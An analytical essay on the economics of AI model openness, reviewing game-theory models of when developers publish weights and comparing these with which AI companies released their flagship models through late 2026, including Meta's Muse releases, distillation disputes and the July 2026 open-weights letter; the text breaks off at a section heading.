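Let *Q* be the customer's effort and *c* a constant that scales its costs, with 1 and 2 marking the two periods. Xu and colleagues choose units so that users' total use of the product equals the customer's effort. The customer's costs are:

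- *cQ*₁² / (1 + *η*₁) in the first period;
- *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*₂)] in the second period, if it stays with the incumbent;
- *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*ᵣ)] in the second period, if it switches to the rival, whose openness is *η*ᵣ.

The number *k* measures how much the customer learns from using the incumbent's model, such as where it fails and how to test it. In the basic version of the game, that knowledge is useful only if the customer stays. The incumbent's first-period openness lowers the cost of switching because the tools and configurations it publishes also help with other models. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen, so a company could adapt both with the same training software.

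Both developers choose maximum openness in the second period because no period follows it. The incumbent also has to match the rival's low fee or lose the customer. The two offers then differ only in the factors 1 + *kQ*₁ and 1 + *η*₁. The customer stays if *kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁, meaning that the incumbent's private learning is worth at least as much as the public help it has given to anyone adapting a rival model.

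### Harvest, Defend or Dominate

Xu and colleagues plot an example in which the customer earns 5 per unit of use, *c* is 1, maximum openness is 1.5, and the incumbent can charge either 2.5 or 0.5. The customer's best first-period effort is (1 + *η*₁)(5 − fee)/2. At the high fee and full openness, this is 3.125, so the incumbent earns 2.5 × 3.125, or 7.81. If *k* is 0.1, the customer's learning is worth 0.31, far below the openness of 1.5, so the customer leaves in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest.

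The incumbent keeps the customer only if its openness is no higher than *k*(5 − fee) / [2 − *k*(5 − fee)]. Under the Defend strategy, it keeps the high fee and cuts openness to that limit. Under the Dominate strategy, it charges the low fee, which encourages more use and therefore more learning, so it can be more open without losing the customer.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest earns | Defend earns | Dominate earns | Incumbent's openness |
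|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning strengthens. When *k* is below 0.192, the incumbent does not try to keep the customer, because it would lose more by reducing openness than the future business is worth. Just above 0.192, openness drops from its full level to 0.32. It then rises gradually to 0.42, until at *k* = 0.237 the incumbent switches to the low fee and openness jumps to 1.14.

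Two developers that look equally open may therefore be in opposite positions. One publishes because it expects to lose its customers anyway, while the other can publish with little risk because its customers are attached to it. An observer could distinguish them by the fees they charge.

### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness, the incumbent in the example can no longer keep its customer, so it charges the high fee to earn what it can in the first period. Xu and colleagues measure the effect on welfare, defined as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

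| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy without the rule | Welfare without the rule | Welfare with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Harvest | 154 | 154 |
| 0.2 | Defend | 56 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 159 | 154 |

At *k* = 0.2, the rule nearly triples welfare. Restricting openness gained the incumbent only 0.10 and left everyone else worse off by about 98.

The last row shows what Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The rule raises openness from 1.41 to 1.5, but the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's first-period effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. First-period welfare drops by 13.0. The customer then switches to a rival that has become slightly easier to adapt, which adds only 8.4 to second-period welfare.

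In this example, the trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Below that range, the rule does no harm. Above it, the rule changes nothing, because the incumbent can charge the low fee and keep its customer at full openness.

Even in this narrow range, the trap exists only because the incumbent has just two fees to choose from. If it could charge anything between 0.5 and 2.5 in the first period, with the rest of the game unchanged, its best fee at *k* = 0.26 would be about 1.19, with openness of 0.98. Welfare would then be about 111, and the rule would raise it to 154. The trap disappears across the whole range. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied a free choice of fees. Their example is a useful warning that developers can respond to a disclosure rule by changing their prices, but it gives little reason to expect such a rule to reduce welfare.

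A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. In another of the paper's examples, the government pays the customer 0.5 per unit of use. When *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy makes the high fee more profitable than the low one. At *k* = 0.185, the incumbent raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and cuts its openness from 0.64 to 0.38, so the customer pays 2.0 even after the subsidy. But at much lower values of *k*, the same subsidy can move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, which makes it fully open.

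### Changing the assumptions

The rise in openness at high *k* depends on experience with one model being nearly useless with others. Xu and colleagues use a second coefficient to set how much of the customer's learning carries over to the rival. In their example, the trap disappears once this coefficient exceeds 0.005, and Dominate never occurs once it exceeds 0.018. By comparison, *k* must exceed 0.237 for Dominate to be the best choice. In practice, much of the work of testing a model and writing instructions for it probably carries over, since most tools support many models. Openness would then fall as learning strengthened and would not recover to near its old level.

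Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are equally capable. They cite Kimi K3 as an open model that came close to strong closed ones, but accept that the best closed models keep some advantages. Under their formulas, a capability gap would change the result. In the Harvest case with *k* = 0.1, the customer compares a factor of 1.31 for staying with 2.5 for leaving. If the rival's model were weak enough to double the cost of reaching any given quality, the second factor would fall to 1.25, and the customer would stay even at full openness. A developer with a large lead could therefore publish everything without losing the customer.

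The leading developers do the opposite, likely because of something the game leaves out. Besides helping with adaptation, published weights give rivals a starting point, so a developer that publishes them shortens its own lead.

In the basic game, the rival always enters. In one extension, it must pay an entry cost and earns at most 2.81 × (1 + *η*₁) if it wins the customer. With an entry cost of 5, the incumbent can keep the rival out by limiting openness to 0.78. It can then charge the high fee in both periods and earn 15.1 at *k* = 0.1, almost twice what it would earn from Harvest. If the entry cost is below 2.81, the incumbent can't keep the rival out even with no openness. If it is above 7.03, the rival stays out however open the incumbent is. As the entry cost rises, the incumbent at *k* = 0.1 therefore switches from full openness to none, then gradually returns to full openness.

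Training a leading AI model is expensive, which might put developers in the middle range. But the rival in this game enters only if fees cover its costs, and a company that trains models to sell more chips or computing does not need fees to cover its costs. The extension also requires the incumbent to fix its second-period fee before the rival decides whether to enter.

In another variation, the incumbent buys the customer and then chooses full openness, because it no longer risks losing the customer to the rival. This result is hard to apply to AI companies that own both a model and an application, because the game has only one application company. In a real market, publishing would also help competing applications.

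### Who controls the fee?

Harvest combines full openness with the high fee. If full openness includes downloadable weights, another company could host the model and charge less. Xu and colleagues respond in an appendix that the fee pays for a service the developer runs, not for the weights. Their main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and charges customers to run it on Alibaba's cloud. IBM does much the same with its Granite models. Xu and colleagues also state in the appendix that the game leaves out rival hosts and customers who run the model themselves.

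That describes the limits of the game accurately, but it doesn't remove the objection. Alibaba's price list shows that a developer can charge something for running a model that anyone may copy, but not that it can charge five times the low fee.

Suppose that at full openness other companies will host the incumbent's model at a price of 1.5, and the incumbent matches them. At *k* = 0.1, Harvest then earns at most 6.56, compared with 6.79 for Defend. If documentation and tools alone can achieve an openness of 0.14, the incumbent would keep its weights secret even though its customer had learned very little. Openness would start low, which removes the fall from the fall-and-rise pattern. This prediction therefore depends more on how far hosts undercut developers in practice than on the strength of learning.

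### A threshold for "open source"

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models the exemptions that some laws offer to open-source AI. A regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 and 1 and a penalty for developers below it. The penalty represents the compliance costs that open-source AI models avoid. A general-purpose developer and a specialist company agree on how to split their revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its AI model, and the specialist improves it for a particular use. The more open the AI model is, the less the improvement costs the specialist.

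A fully open developer earns nothing directly and gains only reputation. A closed developer keeps its share of the revenue, but the specialist can hardly improve its model. Without regulation, developers of weak models tend to choose partial openness because they need the specialist's improvements to make their models worth selling. Developers of strong models stay closed because their models sell well without those improvements.

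Part of this result comes directly from the assumption that the cost of releasing a model, for documentation and safety work, rises one for one with its performance. With the values behind one of the paper's charts and an even split of revenue, each extra unit of performance raises the profit from staying closed, relative to full openness, by 1.34 units, and the assumed release cost accounts for 1.00 of that. Safety work may well cost more for stronger models, but nothing in the paper shows that the cost rises this fast.

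The effect of regulation depends on the model's initial performance. When initial performance is 0.1, the two companies earn 0.047 and 0.049 without any rule, and some combinations of threshold and penalty raise both incomes because the developer becomes more open and the specialist improves the model enough to offset the cost of that openness. When initial performance is 1, the companies start at about 0.49 each, and a higher threshold mostly moves income from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer stays closed and pays the penalty, so both companies earn less and nobody gains access. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

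Qiu and colleagues support their account with data showing that stronger models have more closed components. Their game has only one general-purpose developer, however, so "strong" must mean strong in absolute terms. Read literally, the game implies that developers will close their models as AI improves. Developers have instead kept publishing stronger models every year, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched a closed model released only about three months before it. The prediction is plausible only if it depends on a model's strength relative to its competitors, which the game does not include.

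### Free software against paid software

Economists studied a similar problem when Linux was competing with Microsoft Windows. In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) asked whether a free product that improves faster must eventually replace a paid one. In their model, new users arrive continuously and choose the system that is worth more to them after subtracting its price. Each system improves as more people use it, partly because users report faults and partly because programmers write more software for it. A Linux user contributes *s* times as much to this improvement as a Windows user, with *s* greater than 1.

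If Microsoft cared only about today's profit, it would set its price at half the difference in value between the two systems and win half the new users. Linux would then catch up, because each of its users contributes more to improving it. To stay ahead, Microsoft has to charge less and win a larger share. If a Linux user contributes three times as much as a Windows user (*s* = 3), Microsoft needs at least three-quarters of new users, so its price can be no more than a quarter of the difference in value. A patient Microsoft accepts the lower price, and Windows stays ahead however large *s* becomes.

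The one exception is when the benefit of past use fades so quickly that Microsoft could not keep Windows ahead even by giving it away, and has to leave the market. This case may be more relevant to AI, because developers replace their models about once a year and a popular old model does little to improve the next one. A closed AI developer's lead comes mainly from spending on research and computing, which the game omits. The game therefore supports the idea that a closed leader can hold off free rivals by cutting prices, but gives little guidance on how long it can do so.

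Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also found that, across 45 countries in 2001, Linux had a smaller share of server shipments relative to Windows where software piracy was more common. Their theory predicts this because pirates add to Windows' user base. The evidence was weak, since chance alone would produce a relationship that strong about 9% of the time. In a smaller sample of 22 countries, Linux did better in the ten where government bodies promoted open-source software. But governments may have promoted it where it was already popular, so the comparison cannot show that promotion worked.

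Datamation described the paper as a forecast that Windows would stay dominant in the long term. Windows did stay dominant on desktop computers, but on servers, where the paper's data came from, open-source software became the foundation of most of the internet. The paper modeled a single market with one user base, so its theory could not predict that each system would win a different part of that market.

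*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) models a more realistic choice, in which a company can open its product's base program, the extensions that are useless without it, both or neither. Opening a part lets users improve it but also creates a free competitor. A company without rivals opens only the extensions when user contributions and the value of its paid services are both small. It opens the base when both are somewhat larger, and everything when both are large.

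Weights correspond most naturally to the base program, and tools and protocols to the extensions. Outsiders rarely improve a developer's weights in a form the developer can use, so this theory predicts that a closed developer would publish tools first. Anthropic's decision to open the Model Context Protocol while keeping Claude closed fits this prediction.

Models of competition also predict that a company may become more closed when a free competing product appears, because anything it opens could be combined with that product. In these models, low-quality producers are generally more willing to open their technology than high-quality ones. When two companies' products are similar, one tends to stay closed while the other opens part of its product, because otherwise they would compete too directly.

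### Which predictions could data test?

| Prediction | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker developers publish more (Qiu and colleagues; Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes) | Distance from the frontier and whether the developer published its flagship | Government policy or sales of computing may also explain publication |
| Openness falls, then rises, as learning strengthens (Xu and colleagues) | Time that teams with different amounts of experience need to adapt a model | Somebody has to run the experiment |
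| A closed leader cuts prices to hold its users (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat) | Prices before and after a strong free release | Cheaper computing also lowers prices |
| A free rival makes a paid developer more closed (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes) | What closed developers disclose before and after such a release | Safety concerns could cause the same change |

Xu and colleagues describe the experiment they would need. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams to use one AI model for different lengths of time, then give them all a new task. In an invented example, inexperienced teams take 100 hours to finish the task with that model and experienced teams take 80. The gain from learning is then 100/80 − 1, or 0.25. If the experienced teams take 95 hours with a rival's model, the part of the gain that carries over is 100/95 − 1, or about 0.05. That would easily rule out Dominate in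 the worked example, if a unit of use in the experiment corresponded to one in the game.

Existing data offer a rough check on Harvest. Customers on OpenRouter moved from one open developer to another several times within about a year, as we would expect if learning were weak, although marketplace customers are unusually ready to switch. Harvest also requires a high fee, which fits the data badly. In Menlo Ventures' figures, open models cost less than a fifth as much per token as closed ones. Some of that gap exists because the open models are smaller, but developers of open-weight models do not seem to be companies that publish everything and charge as much as they can. Competition among hosts explains the low prices better.

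The prediction about weaker developers is the easiest to test, but comparing companies at a single date is not enough. Most developers that publish their best models are Chinese, and most of the leaders that keep theirs closed are American, so another difference between the two countries could produce the same pattern. Following individual companies over time would be a better test. If the theory is right, a developer that publishes its flagship while it is behind should start keeping its best model closed as it catches up.

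## Which AI companies release their best models, and why?

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have the strongest AI models, and all four keep their best model closed. Most of the companies behind them release the weights of their best model.

| Developer | Main source of income | Position | Is the flagship downloadable? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its models | At the front | No | None |
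| OpenAI | Access to its models | At the front | No | gpt-oss |
| Google | Advertising, also cloud computing | At the front | No | Gemma 4 |
| Meta | Advertising | At the front | No | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| Amazon | Online shopping, cloud computing | Behind | Yes | Ergo |
| Nvidia | Chips | Behind | Yes | Nemotron |
| Microsoft | Business software, cloud computing | Mostly sells other companies' models | Unclear | Phi (small) |
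| Mistral | Access to its models, services | Behind | Yes | Large 4 and smaller models |
| Thinking Machines | Fine-tuning service | Behind | Yes | Inkling |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Behind | Sometimes | Qwen 3.6 and many others |
| DeepSeek | Access to its models | Behind | Yes | V4 series |
| Moonshot AI | Access to its models | Behind | Yes | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Access to its models, services | Behind | Yes | GLM-5.3 |
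| MiniMax | Apps, access to its models | Behind | Yes | M3 |

Some entries in the table are judgements. Meta is at the front because of Muse Wonder, a closed model it launched in October. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed the model behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. The table treats Ergo as Amazon's flagship, although Amazon has also sold closed models called Nova. Mistral announced Large 4 in mid-October, and The Next Web reported the release of its weights later that month.

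The companies marked "behind" trail the closed frontier by different amounts. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when it was released, and Ergo was nearly six. Lambert estimated that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, had it not been for two American releases in October, Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection. Nvidia and Thinking Machines therefore trail most of the Chinese developers as well as the leaders.

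### Complements or being behind?

If companies release their best models to increase sales of complementary products, we would expect a company to do so when it sells something people need to run or adapt the model, such as chips, cloud computing or fine-tuning. If companies release them because they are behind, we would expect a company to do so when its best model is too weak to earn much.

Leaving out Microsoft and Alibaba, whose records are unclear, the table has twelve companies to test. Whether a company is behind correctly predicts whether it publishes its best model in all twelve cases. Whether it sells complements predicts this correctly in six. Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines sell complements and publish, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta earn their money in ways that don't require anyone to download a model, and they keep their flagships closed. The complements explanation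 fails for Google, which sells cloud computing but keeps Gemini closed, and for Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish models although models are their main business. A generous count would be seven, because Mistral launched a computing service in 2025.

The four leading companies keep their flagship models closed, and the eight that trail them publish theirs. If openness were unrelated to a company's position, this split would have a 1 in 495 chance of occurring. That figure overstates the evidence, because the companies watch and copy each other. Nationality could explain part of the pattern, since all four leaders are American and four of the eight publishers are Chinese. It can't explain all of it, because the other four publishers are Western.

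The table also leaves out some trailing companies that stayed closed. Being behind makes a company more likely to publish its weights but doesn't guarantee it. Lambert puts xAI, the SpaceX-owned maker of the Grok models, in the second tier of frontier developers. xAI has generally sold its newest models without publishing their weights. Amazon's Nova models were also behind and closed, as was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 2025.

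The other half of the rule has held up better, since no company has published the weights of a model that clearly led the field. Tunguz (2026) wrote in July that open models had never taken "an open-water lead", and the best open-weight models released since then have trailed the best closed ones.

### Why Google and Amazon chose differently

The two explanations can be combined by measuring a company's gains and losses from publishing on one scale. Suppose a leading developer earns 100 a year from its model and would lose 60 of that to rival hosts if it published the weights. The free model would also raise spending on cloud computing by 90, of which the developer's own cloud would capture a fifth, or 18. Publishing would therefore leave the developer with a net loss of 42.

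Suppose a trailing developer with a cloud business earns only 10 from its model and would lose 6 by publishing the weights. Publishing this weaker model raises cloud spending by 40, and the developer's cloud captures a fifth of that, or 8, so it comes out 2 ahead. A trailing developer without a cloud business loses the same 6 and needs some other benefit worth at least that much. This example illustrates why Google and Amazon can both sell cloud computing but make opposite choices about publishing, since Google has more model revenue to lose.

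Google can also benefit from open models that other companies pay to develop. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Google's cloud among the places to download the weights, along with services run by Amazon and Microsoft. Google can sell computing to companies that run Meta's model and still be the company to go to for Gemini.

Amazon's Ergo is harder to explain, because by 1 December Amazon could already offer its customers Muse Spark Open and many Chinese models, and another free model adds little when a similar one exists. Amazon had probably committed to training Ergo well before Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights 47 days earlier. Ergo also scored higher than any earlier American open model on Raschka's index, so it gave customers who avoid Chinese models something better. Amazon also resells Anthropic's Claude, and having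 its own substitute may help it negotiate with Anthropic.

Nvidia fits the argument from complements best, because anyone who runs its models needs chips. According to Lambert, it publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models as well as the weights. In September 2026 it bought Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, for nearly $13 billion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Nvidia, the largest chip seller, now controls a distributor that its competitors had helped to fund because nobody controlled it. The purchase also brought Nvidia the core team behind llama.cpp.

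*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes 50 language-model projects supported by governments outside the United States and China. Of these, 43 have published their weights in some form or promised to. The projects have no model revenue to protect. They are far from the frontier and mostly exist to serve a national language or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, so they lose almost nothing by publishing.

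Moonshot and its Chinese competitors do have revenue to lose by releasing their best models. In return, they may gain customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company but will run its model on their own machines. Lambert has found that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. If buyers are that wary of a Chinese model they can run themselves, they would probably be warier of one that only a Chinese company can run. Moonshot would then gain fewer foreign customers by closing its models than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

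### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Meta published its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and kept publishing its best language models for more than two years. The models earned Meta little money directly but gave it a great deal of influence. Chavez counted 36 cases in which a government-backed project disclosed the existing model it had built on, and 14 of them used Llama, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT.

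Llama 4 damaged Meta's reputation in 2025, when critics alleged that the model's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. That June, according to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A month later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

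The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was also Meta's first AI model without open weights. Outside Meta's own apps, only selected partners could use it, through a private preview of the API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Wang gave safety as the reason. Meta had tested the model's biological, chemical and hacking abilities, as well as the risk of losing control of it. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold. Wang said the model was not suitable for open-sourcing "in its current form", and Meta hoped to open later versions.

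In July Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 and began selling access to it, with Zuckerberg emphasising its very low price. Meta's tests put it ahead of Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning, but Fortune (2026) found it behind the flagships of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard. Trailing those companies doesn't explain why Meta kept the model closed. It may have wanted to win paying developers, since it could afford low prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like Google, can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, unlike AI companies that depend on subscriptions and API fees.

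Meta changed direction again in August. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, then promised five days later, on 10 August, to publish them. The same day it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta is therefore the American lab that Mozilla described as returning to open weights in the summer of 2026. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg promising only to resume releasing "some" open models.

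Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model when the company promised to release the model's weights, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. By the time the weights came out 66 days later, on 15 October, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days before, the much stronger Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the published version, Muse Spark Open, as Muse Spark 1.2, though some observers thought it was a newer model that safety training had damaged. Lambert estimates that the safety training lowered its score on a general index by about one point.

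Muse Spark Open became the strongest American open-weight model at the time. It was better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June but worse than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Meta released it under a restrictive licence and withheld the model that could compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By December 2026, Meta had returned to open weights but no longer published its flagship model, as it had in early 2025.

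#### Do Meta's stated reasons explain its choices?

Safety could explain both the refusal in April and the release in October. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. The extra training should stop casual users from getting dangerous help when they run the model without Meta's other protections, but it offers much less protection against someone who removes the safeguards by fine-tuning.

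A better safety argument is that the release added little danger, because stronger Chinese models were already public. But this argument applies to any company that is behind, and the commercial explanation also predicts that such companies will release their models. An observer could tell the two explanations apart if Meta kept a model closed on safety grounds after rivals had published equally capable ones, or published a model that was both the best in the world and dangerous by Meta's own thresholds, but Meta has done neither yet.

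In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made the opposite case from his warning a year earlier. He argued that it was dangerous to let a few institutions control superintelligence and that a balance of power would keep people safe. PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words and no mention of advertising, Meta's main business. If that principle decided what Meta published, Meta would have had the most reason to publish Muse Wonder, but it launched that model as a closed product two months after the essay.

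Other people have suggested more practical motives. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to win support from users and the government. Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models, and argued against restricting foreign ones. Futurum Group sees the releases as a way for Meta to get its AI onto hardware it does not control. Muse Glimmer runs on a PC with one graphics card, and Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta has long depended on phones that run Apple's and Google's software, so this motive is believable, though few people will buy two of those Apple computers to run Muse Spark Open.

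Meta has also promised to let an independent board approve its safety criteria for releasing models and check whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board uses this role to oppose releases Meta wants, Meta's decisions will become harder to predict from its revenue alone.

### Open smaller models, closed larger ones

Google and OpenAI have been more consistent than Meta. Google publishes Gemma's weights and keeps Gemini closed. The licence for the first three generations of Gemma let Google remotely restrict how people used the models, but Google released Gemma 4 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

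OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 fits neither explanation neatly, since OpenAI was a leader and did not sell chips or computing. But OpenAI had little to lose, because customers who needed its best model would still pay for GPT-5, which it launched the same week. The release also gave developers an American alternative to Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones that summer and then extended their lead.

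OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b soon fell behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out the following April, scored about 11 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, includes no OpenAI release after gpt-oss. One open release from a leading company is therefore weak evidence that it will release another. OpenAI would have to keep replacing gpt-oss to remain a serious source of open models, and each replacement would have to be good enough to attract users but too weak to draw customers away from its paid models.

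Alibaba does something similar, though it is further behind. In 2025 it released open Qwen3 models but kept Qwen3-Max closed. In 2026 it released Qwen 3.6 under Apache 2.0, and in July it previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Tunguz listed among upcoming open releases. Chavez nevertheless saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed.

Alibaba's cloud business can benefit from either open or closed models. Open Qwen models lead more people to rent computing, but some of them will rent it from other companies. A closed Qwen-Max attracts fewer people, but all of them have to use Alibaba. Keeping a model closed becomes the better choice as the model improves, because more customers will switch clouds to get it. Google's example suggests that Alibaba will close more of its models if it catches up with the leaders, even though it sells the computing used to run them.

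That makes Alibaba a useful company to watch. It has a large cloud business, a strong reputation among open-model developers and a history of keeping some models back. A fully open Qwen flagship at the frontier would be good evidence for the complements explanation, but both Google's record and the theory about weaker developers predict a closed one.

### How distillation helps followers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A company that is behind sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the company much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

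A follower can cheaply buy a leading model's answers to train its own model. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (2 billion tokens in total) would cost $50,000, while leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leader would earn that $50,000, but the sale would reduce its advantage.

Companies also distil their own models. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from one of its larger Muse models, and Hugging Face (2026) describes Glimmer as suited to coding, document analysis and personal assistants that run on the user's own machine. The practice is uncontroversial, unlike distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

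Distillation helps followers stay within a few months of the leader but gives them no obvious way to overtake it, because they must get access to each new model, collect its answers, train on them and test the result. They also still need a good model to start from. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, which has a larger and stronger base model. After adjusting for their scores on the kinds of task Meta had trained them for, Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks. If the same is true of distilled models, a follower that copies answers without an equally strong base will score closer to the leader on familiar tests than on new ones. Open models do lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, though there are other possible explanations for that.

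#### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He said these actions broke American export rules and the AI companies' terms of service.

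Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about the remedy, arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. That doesn't imply that Moonshot did nothing wrong. Nvidia gains from the spread of open models because it sells chips to anyone who runs them, just as Anthropic gains if the government restricts companies that copy its models.

Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training K3, unless it had access to an earlier version. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than that to build from scratch. The last stages matter a great deal for coding and agent work, where K3 was strong, but distillation from Fable cannot explain most of the computing and engineering that went into K3.

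#### Why leaders might restrict access

Besides avoiding lost fees, closed developers have a reason to stay closed because competitors can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer that sells access through an API can look for suspicious patterns of use, block accounts, refuse customers in certain countries and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of this. A competitor can then run the model unobserved as often as it likes and read the exact probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training than the finished answer.

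The risk of being copied also gives leading companies a reason to hold back their strongest models altogether. A leader could keep its best model for internal use, train a cheaper one on its outputs and sell only the cheaper one. Competitors could then copy only the cheaper model. The measured lag between companies might not change, because it covers only public models, but the real gap would grow.

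Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied Washington for help with large-scale distillation. Meta signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, which defends distillation, but Lambert notes that the licence conditions of its own Muse Spark Open also cover the model's outputs. This leaves it unclear whether a developer may safely train another model on them.

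### Who signed the July 2026 letter?

On 24 July, two days after news of the accusation against Moonshot, Microsoft and many other companies published their letter defending open weights. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and not to treat distillation as theft. They accepted that unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models were a legitimate concern.

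| What the company mainly sells | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | |
| Cloud computing, among other things | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba |
| Hosting for open models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | |
| Computers | Dell, Lenovo | |
| Products that use AI models | Notion, Replit, Uber, Spotify | |
| Advertising | Meta | |
| Access to its own models | OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
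| Fine-tuning of open models | | Thinking Machines |

Most signatories gain when models are cheap, because they either sell what people need to run models or buy models to put in their own products. Of the seven companies that first hosted Muse Spark Open on their API platforms, all but OpenRouter signed. Investors signed as well, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst. Lambert counts investors who want to protect the companies they own among the supporters of open models. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, did not sign. The argument from complements explains who lobbies for other companies' models to be open much better than it explains who opens their own.

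The Chinese developers' absence is weak evidence about their interests. The letter is about American leadership in AI, so they had an obvious reason not to sign, or they may not have been invited. The organisers did accept some foreign companies, including Mistral, Siemens and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

Google and OpenAI could sign the letter without contradicting their own practice because it doesn't commit signatories to releasing any models. It recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. Google already divides its work that way between Gemini and Gemma. SpaceX also signed, although xAI sells its newest Grok models.

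Anthropic did not sign, which fits its business, since it makes its money from closed models and publishes no weights. Thinking Machines did not sign either, though nine days earlier it had published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. OpenAI signed but has not published the weights of a flagship model since.

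## Can a company that gives away its weights recover its costs?

Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their best models and also sell access to the models. Any other host can download those weights and sell access too. Training is a fixed cost, while the cost of running a model grows with every request. The developer has to recover both costs, but other hosts only have to cover the cost of running the model.

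### A break-even example

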